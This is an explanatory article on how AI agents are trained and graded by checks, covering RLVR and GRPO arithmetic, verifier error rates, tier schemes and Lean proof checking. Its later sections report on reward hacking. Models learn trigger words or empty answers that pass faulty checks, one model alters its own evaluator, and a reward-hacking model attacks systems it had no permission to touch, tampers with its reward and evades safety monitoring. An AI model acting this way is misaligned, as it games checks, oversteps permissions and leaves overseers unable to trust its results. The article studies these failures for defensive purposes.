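# Strong and weak verifiers for AI agents: formal, executable and physical checks, and what stands in when they are missing

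## How agents are trained and graded by checks

A verifier, or check, is any procedure that takes a piece of work and returns a verdict or score on whether it meets the task. AI developers need verifiers both to train language models and to evaluate them. Some tasks have excellent verifiers. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, can settle whether a proof holds, and a software project's tests can show whether a repaired program works again. Most research tasks have nothing comparable, so developers fall back on cited documents, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, or a model's opinion of the work.

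A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act, read the result and act again, for instance by searching the web or running a program. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on engineering analysis, adopts the increasingly common definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools, from workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of steps in advance.

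A research agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses its own next step in at least one stage of research, such as forming a hypothesis, running an experiment or writing up the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition for its survey. The definition covers systems that only propose ideas and systems that go from idea to finished manuscript, but excludes chat sessions in which a person directs every step.

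An agent's verifier may be a program, a trained model or a person. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* uses the word in this broad sense, but notes that it usually means a neural network that approximates the true check. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers, lists the inputs as the task, a reference specification and the model's attempt. The specification states exactly what counts as success. The output is often just pass or fail, but it can also be a graded score.

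Grading an agent also requires choosing which part of its work to check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but only a check of the airline's database can confirm that the reservation exists.

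### Four uses of a verdict

Developers put verdicts to work in four ways. One is as a training reward, where the verdict changes the model itself.

Checks are also used to score agents on benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of real problem reports from Python projects. The evaluator runs the project's tests on each proposed repair, which counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. Because an agent's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat each task. They can summarise the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or as pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%.

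Pass@k overstates an agent's performance unless something can pick out the successful attempt. Choosing among several attempts is the third use of a verdict. In the simplest form, best-of-N selection, the model produces N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, goes further by running an evolutionary search over programs, guided by the verifier's scores. Using verdicts this way improves the answer to one problem and need not change the model.

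The last use of a check is as a gate, which the agent must pass before it continues or hands over its work. The coding agent described in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) runs all relevant verifiers before it opens a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and a failure blocks the request. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* describes an experiment in which the software company LangChain kept the model fixed but changed the surrounding software, raising the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 52.8 to 66.5. One change required the agent to verify its work before declaring itself done; the unmodified agent had tended to reread its solution instead of running it. The engineers also rewrote the prompt and added detection of repeated commands, among other changes, so the gate's share of the gain is unknown. A gate also needs protection from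 the agent, so Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises developers to block edits to the test files while the agent is fixing the code under test.

A wrong verdict from a check that accepts or rejects an agent's work spoils only that piece of work, but a wrong verdict during training changes the model and so affects everything it does afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

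The main method for training on verdicts is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that second model with a program that, for example, compares a final answer with a reference or runs code written by the model being trained.

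In each round of training, the training software has the model attempt a task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An algorithm then compares each attempt's reward with the others and adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the rest less likely.

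In symbols, the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ V(x, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a task from the training set, y is the model's attempt at x, and V is the verifier's reward. E is the average over tasks and attempts. If rewards are 0 or 1, J is the model's pass rate. Whether an attempt is actually correct affects J only through V.

The comparison within the group is the part that needs arithmetic. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

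advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

If a model attempts a maths problem eight times and passes twice, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. For k passes among G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Training pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the two passing attempts and weakly away from what it did in the six failed ones.

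If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a group that splits four to four produces the largest update. Bay and Yearick took the success rates of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 215,608 maths problems and calculated that 44% of the problems would yield no update with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight attempts fail in about two groups out of three.

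The variants of GRPO in the paper's title differ in how they treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. DAPO replaces groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Across tasks, this removes the extra weight that GRPO puts on very easy and very hard problems. Neither variant can improve the model using a task it always fails, so even a perfect verifier doesn't help in training until the model passes it at least occasionally.

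An agent's attempt is a sequence of perhaps dozens of actions, and plain GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. A pointless click in a successful run gets as much credit as the click that solved the task. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, keeps the outcome reward and adds a reward for each step. This requires a way to judge individual steps, which the outcome check does not provide.

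### Right and wrong verdicts

A check can pass a wrong program if the specification is incomplete. Suppose an agent must write a program that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The specification must require that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

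A false accept is a verdict that passes wrong work. Suppose a verifier tests a sorting program on three short lists, none of which contains the same number twice. A program that drops duplicates will pass, although it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A false reject is a verdict that fails correct work. If the verifier compares the program's output with stored text character by character, a correct program can fail because it prints no spaces between the numbers. Gupta and Joshi give a similar example from mathematics, in which a checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

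Most of the literature, including *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calls false accepts false positives and false rejects false negatives. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong work that passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct work that fails. One rate alone is little help in judging a verifier, since a verifier that passes everything never rejects correct work.

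A false accept can make GRPO reinforce a wrong attempt. If all eight attempts at a hard task are wrong, the group should produce no update. But if the verifier passes one by mistake, the mean reward becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. This is larger than the advantage each correct attempt received when two of eight passed.

A verifier is sound if whatever passes it is correct in the sense checked. Testing a sorting program on three lists is not a sound check, because the program could still fail on a list nobody tried. A sound check would be a proof, verified by a proof assistant, that the program returns the same numbers in ascending order for every possible list. Even a useless program can pass a sound check if the specification leaves something out. For example, one can prove that a program that always returns an empty list returns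 its numbers in ascending order. Soundness only guarantees that the work meets the specification, so somebody still has to make sure that the specification matches what they meant.

Vague specifications also cause false rejects. Anthropic's guide to evaluations describes an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, an agent can fail even if its script is correct. The guide recommends writing tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

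### Checks that need a stored answer

A short program can check a sorting task by reading through the output to confirm that it is in order, and counting to confirm that each item appears as many times as in the input. Nobody needs to have sorted the list beforehand.

In competition mathematics, by contrast, a program can check an answer only against a stored one, because nothing about a number such as 204 shows that it is right. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such stored answers privileged information. RLVR on mathematics relies heavily on them. They are available during training, but the model never sees them, and developers hope that what it learns will carry over to problems without stored answers.

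A stored answer therefore works for training and benchmarks, where someone has already solved the problems, but it can't be used to select attempts or build a gate for a problem that nobody has solved. A check that needs only the task still works on unsolved problems, which is why AlphaEvolve can search for solutions that no one has yet found. In an intermediate case, an agent that has only a written description of a program can have a model write test cases from the description and then run them, but the tests will repeat any misreading of the description.

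### Six kinds of signal

The verdicts available to agents come from six kinds of source:

- A formal check uses a proof assistant to confirm that a proof follows from its axioms, as when the proof assistant Lean checked the agent-written proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.
- An executable check runs a program to reach its verdict, whether by testing code, scoring predictions on data held back for the purpose or comparing an answer with a key.
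- A physical check takes a measurement, or runs a simulation in place of one, to see whether a material or a molecule behaves as the agent predicted.
- Source grounding compares a claim with the document it cites and passes the claim if the document supports it.
- A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as citation counts for the importance of a paper.
- Model judgement is a grade from a language model, on its own work or another model's.

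Formal, executable and physical checks are strong because their results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the work. The remaining three are weak signals, which can be favourable even when the work is wrong. Ding and colleagues rank checks and signals from proof assistants at the top to a model's own judgement at the bottom. One piece of work may need several of them. For a market report, an exact match can settle a company's quarterly revenue and source grounding can catch unsupported claims, but according to Anthropic's guide, experts may disagree about whether the report is comprehensive.

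## How strong a check is, and what its errors cost

A check can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Ding and colleagues rank checks by soundness and by resistance to gaming, which is how hard it is for an agent to pass without doing the work. A badly calibrated balance is unsound because it passes samples of the wrong weight, but an agent cannot change its reading by arguing. A thorough set of software tests, however, is easy to game if the agent can edit the test files.

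A check should also be independent of the system it checks. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) defines a check as independent when the causes of its errors are unrelated to the causes of the system's errors. A second language model does not meet this condition because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the verdicts of nine leading models, acting as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes.

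Coverage, meaning how much of the claim the check tests, also matters. In one of Yin's experiments, a parameter in a maths problem could be 0 or 2, but the model answered only 2. A check that substituted 2 into the problem passed the answer because 2 is a valid solution. More careful substitution would not have revealed the missing 0, because the check tested only the value the model gave. A symbolic solver catches the omission by computing all the solutions and comparing them with the model's answer.

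### The eight tiers

Ding and colleagues sort the signals available to research agents into eight tiers, with the strongest first:

| Tier | Signal | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests, including tests of single steps | Coding agents |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Citation or source grounding | Literature research |
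| V | Proxy rewards and learned verifiers | Automated loops that optimise a score |
| VI | Judgement of a human expert | Work shared between people and AI |
| VII | Agreement among agents, logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | A model's own judgement | Model judges |

Ding and colleagues rank human experts below citation checks and proxy rewards, and explain that the order reflects how far the agent can influence the verdict. A confident, fluent account can mislead a person but can't change whether a program passes its tests. They also cite experiments in which human oversight failed. In Wang and Wang (2026), people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only what its programs displayed, and the agent never completed a full task. The feedback could not locate the fault because many different faults in the code can produce the same visible symptom. When the feedback drew on the code itself,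 the agent began to converge on working programs. Other studies found that people who overestimate their own skill rely too little on good advice, and that explanations do not reliably help people tell good advice from bad.

None of these experiments compared experts with citation checks or proxy rewards on the same work, so they don't settle the order, and the survey itself gives reasons to doubt it. Ding and colleagues point out that a correctly cited source does not entail a correct conclusion, and that a learned verifier is a model an agent can game. An expert may notice that the cited study is badly designed, which comparing the claim with its source cannot reveal. Elsewhere they list "a human with access to ground truth" among the most reliable independent checks, next to executable tests and held-out measurements. An expert's tier seems to depend on what the expert can see and do.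 Someone who skims a finished manuscript belongs near the bottom, but someone who reruns the experiment is using an executable or physical check.

A single scale also works only if soundness and resistance to gaming rise together, as Ding and colleagues assume. Physical measurements fit this assumption poorly. They are very hard to fake, but a successful prediction does not establish the theory behind it, because a wrong theory can also predict the right number.

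The ranking doesn't account for false rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer checkers, which belong in tier II, almost never pass a wrong answer in mathematics, but on general science questions they recognise only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Quality also varies within a tier. Two model-based verifiers in the same survey passed 33.6% and 2.0% of wrong answers, on different test sets, and the stricter one rejected 39.2% of correct answers. The tiers give a reasonable first guess about a kind of check, but a developer still has to measure the particular check in use.

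### Levels based on the specification

Yin's alternative has six levels. It asks where the standard for success comes from and what a pass guarantees:

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the text of the task | The work matches the rules |
| L2 | Independent facts, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
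| L3 | A property that a procedure can always decide | For that property, the answers are correct and none is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | A universal verifier | Everything, which is impossible |

L5 is impossible for three reasons. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. Claims about the world depend on facts that no formal system contains. Some questions, such as matters of taste, have no true answer to check against.

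Both schemes put proof assistants at or near the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They differ in the middle because Ding and colleagues classify the instrument, while Yin classifies how it is used. In Yin's scheme, a symbolic solver is at L2 if it only substitutes the proposed answers into the problem, and at L3 if it computes all the solutions. More data cannot lift a check from L2 to L3, since no amount of sampling proves that nothing lies between the samples. Claims about the open world, such as a medical diagnosis, can't rise above L2. Human experts have no level of their own, but Yin has them fix the specification and audit the check.

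A strong check does not make the whole system accurate. Yin built a maths system around a verifier that had passed all 42 of its calibration tests. In three runs on the same 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13, while the language model without the verifier solved all 20 every time. Most of the variation between runs came from how the model split the problems into parts. When the model posed the wrong sub-problem, the verifier correctly checked the answer to that sub-problem but did not check whether it was the right one to solve.

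The levels have had little testing. Language models that applied Yin's procedure without seeing Yin's classifications agreed with Yin only moderately, scoring 0.43 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yin has not yet tried the procedure with independent human raters.

### One system, several claims

Both schemes grade the check behind a claim, so one system can earn several grades. Ding and colleagues give the example of a chip-design agent. The circuit description it submits earns tier II, because a hidden program runs and tests it. For layout qualities that simulation does not score, the agent relies on an assessment by a model that can read images, which is tier VIII.

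The checks on an agent that controls a telescope are similarly uneven. Follow-up observations show whether it was right to point the telescope at a particular object, so that decision is in tier III. Its interpretation of the object's spectrum is in tier VI or lower because nothing in the loop checks it. Similarly, an agent that fits equations to data can show that its equation predicts unseen measurements, but many equations may fit those measurements, so its claim to have found the true physical law remains unchecked.

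Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim tends to make the others seem more credible. A reader who learns that the telescope agent picked a good target may also trust its reading of the spectrum. To prevent this, a developer would have to state the check behind each claim separately. Yin's procedure also requires this, because a system can be at L4 for the claim that a theorem is proved and at L0 for the claim that the answer to the original question is correct.

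### When most candidates are wrong

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 candidate solutions to hard problems, of which 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. A check that passes 95% of the correct candidates and 5% of the wrong ones will pass 95 correct candidates and 495 wrong ones. Only 16% of the candidates that pass are correct.

In general, if a share p of the candidates is correct, r0 is the false-accept rate and r1 is the false-reject rate, then:

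correct share of what passes = p(1 − r1) / [p(1 − r1) + (1 − p)r0]

When correct work is rare, the false-accept rate matters far more than the false-reject rate. If the check in the example passed every correct candidate, the correct share of what passes would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it instead passed 0.1% of the wrong candidates rather than 5%, about 10 wrong candidates would pass, and the correct share would be 91%. Even that check would be too weak for a harder search with 1 correct candidate in 10,000, where only 9% of what passes would be correct.

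The same check can therefore be adequate for one job and nearly useless for another, depending on how many of the agent's answers are correct to begin with. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a model-based verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. If half of an agent's answers were correct, 71% of those that passed such a verifier would be correct. If only 1 in 100 answers were correct, about 2% of those that passed would be correct.

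A second check helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. If work had to pass two independent checks, each with a 5% error rate, 0.25% of wrong work and 90% of correct work would get through. In the original example, this would raise the share of accepted work that is correct from 16% to 78%. If the second check always agreed with the first, the share would stay at 16%.

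Retrying until something passes is also risky. If an agent cannot do a task at all, and the check wrongly accepts 5% of attempts at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrong answer will pass in 20 attempts. More computing power allows more attempts, which raises that chance.

### Random errors in training

Random errors do less damage in training, where the model learns from the average difference between good and bad attempts. If the check is perfect, a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the check makes random errors, a correct attempt earns 1 with probability 1 − r1, so its average reward is 1 − r1. A wrong attempt earns 1 only through a false accept, so its average reward is r0. The gap between them is:

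(1 − r1) − r0 = 1 − r0 − r1

If the check accepts 10% of wrong work and rejects 20% of correct work, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong work shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Training still improves the model, but more slowly. If the two error rates add up to 1, the gap is zero and the verdicts carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, the check accepts wrong work more often than correct work, and training makes the model worse.

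Cai and colleagues undo the shrinkage by adjusting each reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1)

With the same error rates, a pass becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14. A correct attempt passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong attempt passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect check would give, so the correction is unbiased. Individual rewards can still be wrong, and the correction makes those errors larger. If the error rates add up to 0.9, the gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail grows from 1 to 10.

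Standard GRPO would cancel the correction, because adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change its advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore omit the division by the group's standard deviation.

The paper proposes a second method, forward correction, which needs only the false-reject rate, r1. It gives each passing attempt a weight of r1 and each failing attempt a weight of r1 − 1. If r1 is 20%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then zero for a correct attempt and −0.7 for a wrong one. The model learns by moving away from wrong attempts, and on average false rejects no longer push it away from correct ones.

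Cai and colleagues estimated the false-reject rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. If a rule-based checker passes 300 answers and the small model overturns 6 rejections in a 10% sample, that suggests 60 false rejects in all and a false-reject rate of 60/360, or 17%.

In their first experiments, Cai and colleagues added random errors to the rewards on purpose, with a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 20%. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on the true rewards. They then trained four models with the natural errors of a rule-based checker. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt across six maths benchmarks:

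| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Model judge | Rule-based checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. The choice of verifier had a larger effect. With a model judge as the only source of reward, all four models did worse than with the rule-based checker, and the Llama model ended up below its starting point. Three of the four models also did worse than with the rule-based checker alone when the answers the small model flagged for reinstatement were accepted without the correction.

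Other experiments confirm that training can work despite a lot of random error. In results that Gupta and Joshi report, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2. Their Qwen2.5-7B model still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, the gap is zero, and the model learned nothing. The gap is not the only factor, though, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. Rad and colleagues (2026) compared checks with the same gap of 0.3 on programming tasks. Training ended at a score of 16.0 with mostly false rejects and 14.6 with mostly false accepts, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

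The formula assumes that errors do not depend on what the model writes. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption mildly, by making false rejects more common for some answer formats than for others, and both corrections still worked. Uncorrected training lowered the model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the corrections raised it to about 31% and 32%. In a harder test by Zhu and Kang (2026), the reference answers were wrong in the same ways as the model's mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

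### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Suppose an honest method solves a task 30% of the time, while a shortcut never solves it but always passes the check. The average reward is 0.3 for the honest method and 1 for the shortcut, so training favours the shortcut. Suppose one of the eight attempts in a GRPO group takes the shortcut and the other seven are honest, two of them successful. The three attempts that pass get an advantage of +1.29 each, and the five that fail get −0.77 each. The honest attempts therefore average −0.18, so training steers the model away from the only method that ever solves the task.

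At the start, the shortcut may hardly affect the error rate. If 1 attempt in 100 uses it, the check wrongly accepts about 1.4% of wrong work. Random errors at that rate would be almost harmless, but the model can learn to use the shortcut. As the shortcut grows from 1% of attempts to all of them, the pass rate rises from 31% to 100% and the share of correct work falls from 30% to zero. Once every attempt passes, the model stops learning and keeps using the shortcut.

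In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors on adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, a task where they always knew the correct answer. Trained with an accurate check, two small models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then repeated the training with different errors built into the check.

Random errors and systematic false rejects mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the check rejected every answer written in English. Almost no correct answer passed at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic. The other model evaded the language detector by padding its answers with repeated words.

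Systematic false accepts did lasting damage, and how much depended on the behaviour they encouraged. When the check passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word but still worked through the sum. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under an accurate check. When the word was "python", the model began to write program-like text and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

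Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the rewarded behaviour occurs before training and whether it tends to accompany correct work. They measure the latter by averaging the advantages a perfect check would have given all attempts that contain the trigger. Common behaviours with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare behaviours with a negative average mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

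The check's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a check that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. They then had it accept near misses on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. Training went worse, apparently because the check now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

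The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, 5 of 10 training runs against a model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. But not every systematic error is exploitable. Zhang and colleagues trained a model against programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The training reward was 8 points too high, but the model did no worse on new problems and the false accepts did not increase over 800 steps. Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 use models from the Qwen family.

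Developers usually cannot detect the problem from the verdicts alone. In the shortcut example, the pass rate rises from 31% to 100%, just as it would if the model had mastered the task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers. They propose auditing some of the attempts, which means separately finding out whether they are correct, and adding a correction based on the results. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, but it works only if the correction outweighs the reward for passing the faulty check.

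Audits may have to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Reward hacking and its wider effects

Reward hacking is earning the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Anthropic describes specification gaming, a closely related idea, as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. Neither requires an intention to cheat, because a model tries many things and training reinforces whatever passes the check.

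Hacking starts more easily when honest success is rare, because a hack may then be the only attempt in its group to get any reward. It also depends on the model, since some models never find the exploit and others can learn to hack from another model's examples. Khalifa and colleagues, in work that Gupta and Joshi summarise, first trained six models on examples from another model, of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack. A model can also succeed at hacking after early failures. When Wu and colleagues let a model modify its own evaluator, its first attempts at hacking failed and it stopped trying for a time, but it later tried again and succeeded.

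Reward hacking leads a model to do its task badly, and the habit may also spread to other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through specially written training documents. They then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that were open to those hacks. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to coding. The documents alone did not have this effect, which suggests that the hacking itself was the cause.

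Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce only part of this when they repeated the experiments with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four models learned to hack under most training settings when the prompt described the hacks, even though it told them not to use them. Two of the four learned to hack when they knew about the hacks only from documents.

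Wider misbehaviour followed less reliably. Among the models that learned to hack from documents alone, Golechha and colleagues found average rates of misaligned answers ranging from 5.7% to 12.8% across six evaluations. Most of this misalignment came from a single evaluation, which tests whether a model will frame a colleague. The model with the 12.8% average misbehaved in 65% of cases on that evaluation and in no more than 5.5% on any other. In contrast to Anthropic's result, the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. One of the control models, which had the same training with the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. It is therefore harder to say how much of the misbehaviour in these models was caused by the hacking.

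In Anthropic's own follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew could be hacked. They wanted to approximate a normal training run by a company that had made little effort to prevent hacking. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked systems it had no permission to touch, including some it had described as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

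The model misbehaved when it could see a way to satisfy a grader or raise its score. In evaluations with no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave, it appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. They chose vulnerable environments on purpose, so the experiment shows what uncontrolled reward hacking can lead to, but not how often ordinary training produces the same result. They also report that normal behavioural evaluations gave very little indication that this model was misaligned, so safety testing can miss this kind of misalignment.

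## Formal checks: proof assistants and the statements they check

A model can learn to exploit a check only if the check sometimes passes wrong work, and proof assistants do this less often than any other check. But they require proofs to be written in a formal language, with every step spelled out. Most AI work on proofs uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean's users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, which held over two million lines of formal mathematics by 2025 (Yao, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, master's thesis, MIT).

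### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. This one says that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before the symbol := is the statement, which is that for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" yields a proof of "q and p". The second line is the proof, which Lean's users call a proof term. In it, h.right is the proof of q contained in h, h.left is the proof of p, and And.intro combines the two into a proof of "q and p".

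Lean treats a proposition as a type, much as a programming language treats "whole number" as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, a small part of Lean called the kernel works out the proof's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. The statement gives `h` the type `p ∧ q`, so `h.right` has type `q` and `h.left` has type `p`. The term `And.intro h.right h.left` therefore has type `q ∧ p`, which matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it. With the two parts in the other order, the term would have type `p ∧ q` and the kernel would reject it, though a mathematician would hardly notice the difference.

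In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro sets out the core of Lean's logic in 13 typing rules. Under one of them, if f turns anything of type A into something of type B, and a has type A, then f applied to a has type B. Another allows calculation, so the kernel can accept 2 + 2 = 4 by working out both sides.

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and other parts of Lean turn the tactics into a term. If a faulty tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it. The kernel examines only the term, so nobody has to trust the tactic or language model that produced it.

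An author can still leave a gap on purpose, by writing "sorry" in place of a proof or by declaring a new axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and both kinds of gap appear in that list. Any axiom on it needs an explanation, except the three that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on. These state that propositions which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that objects declared equivalent become equal when Lean groups them together.

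### Uses in training and search

In training, the kernel's verdict serves as the reward for each attempt. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), another MIT thesis, cites DeepSeek-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as systems that learned this way. A sound kernel never rewards a wrong proof, but it gives no partial credit, so a proof with the right idea and one missing detail gets the same zero reward as a nonsensical one.

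A sound kernel also makes it safe to keep retrying until a proof passes. According to Tan, the openly available system Goedel-Prover generated up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems and kept the first that passed.

After each tactic, Lean reports either an error or the goals that remain, so a search program can abandon a branch at its first error instead of waiting for a complete proof. A branch without errors may still never reach a proof, so AlphaProof uses a second network to estimate which partial proofs are promising. Yao compared two tree-search designs with a plain agent that keeps revising a single attempt. The better search design solved more problems of medium difficulty at lower cost, but the plain agent did better on the hardest problems, where uninterrupted work mattered most.

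Developers also use proof assistants to generate training data. Far more mathematics exists in ordinary language than in Lean, so they have a model translate problems into formal statements, let a prover attempt them, and train the next version on the proofs that the proof assistant accepts. A mistranslated problem can still produce useful training data, because the proof is correct even if the statement isn't the one intended. A false statement wastes effort, but the prover can show that it is false by proving its negation.

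Systems can also pose their own statements. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and trained on them. The kernel can check whether such a system has proved a conjecture, but not whether the conjecture was worth proving.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Mathematicians had expected a full translation of the proof into Lean to take years. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents finished one in 11 days. It is about 13 million lines long, over five times the size of Mathlib.

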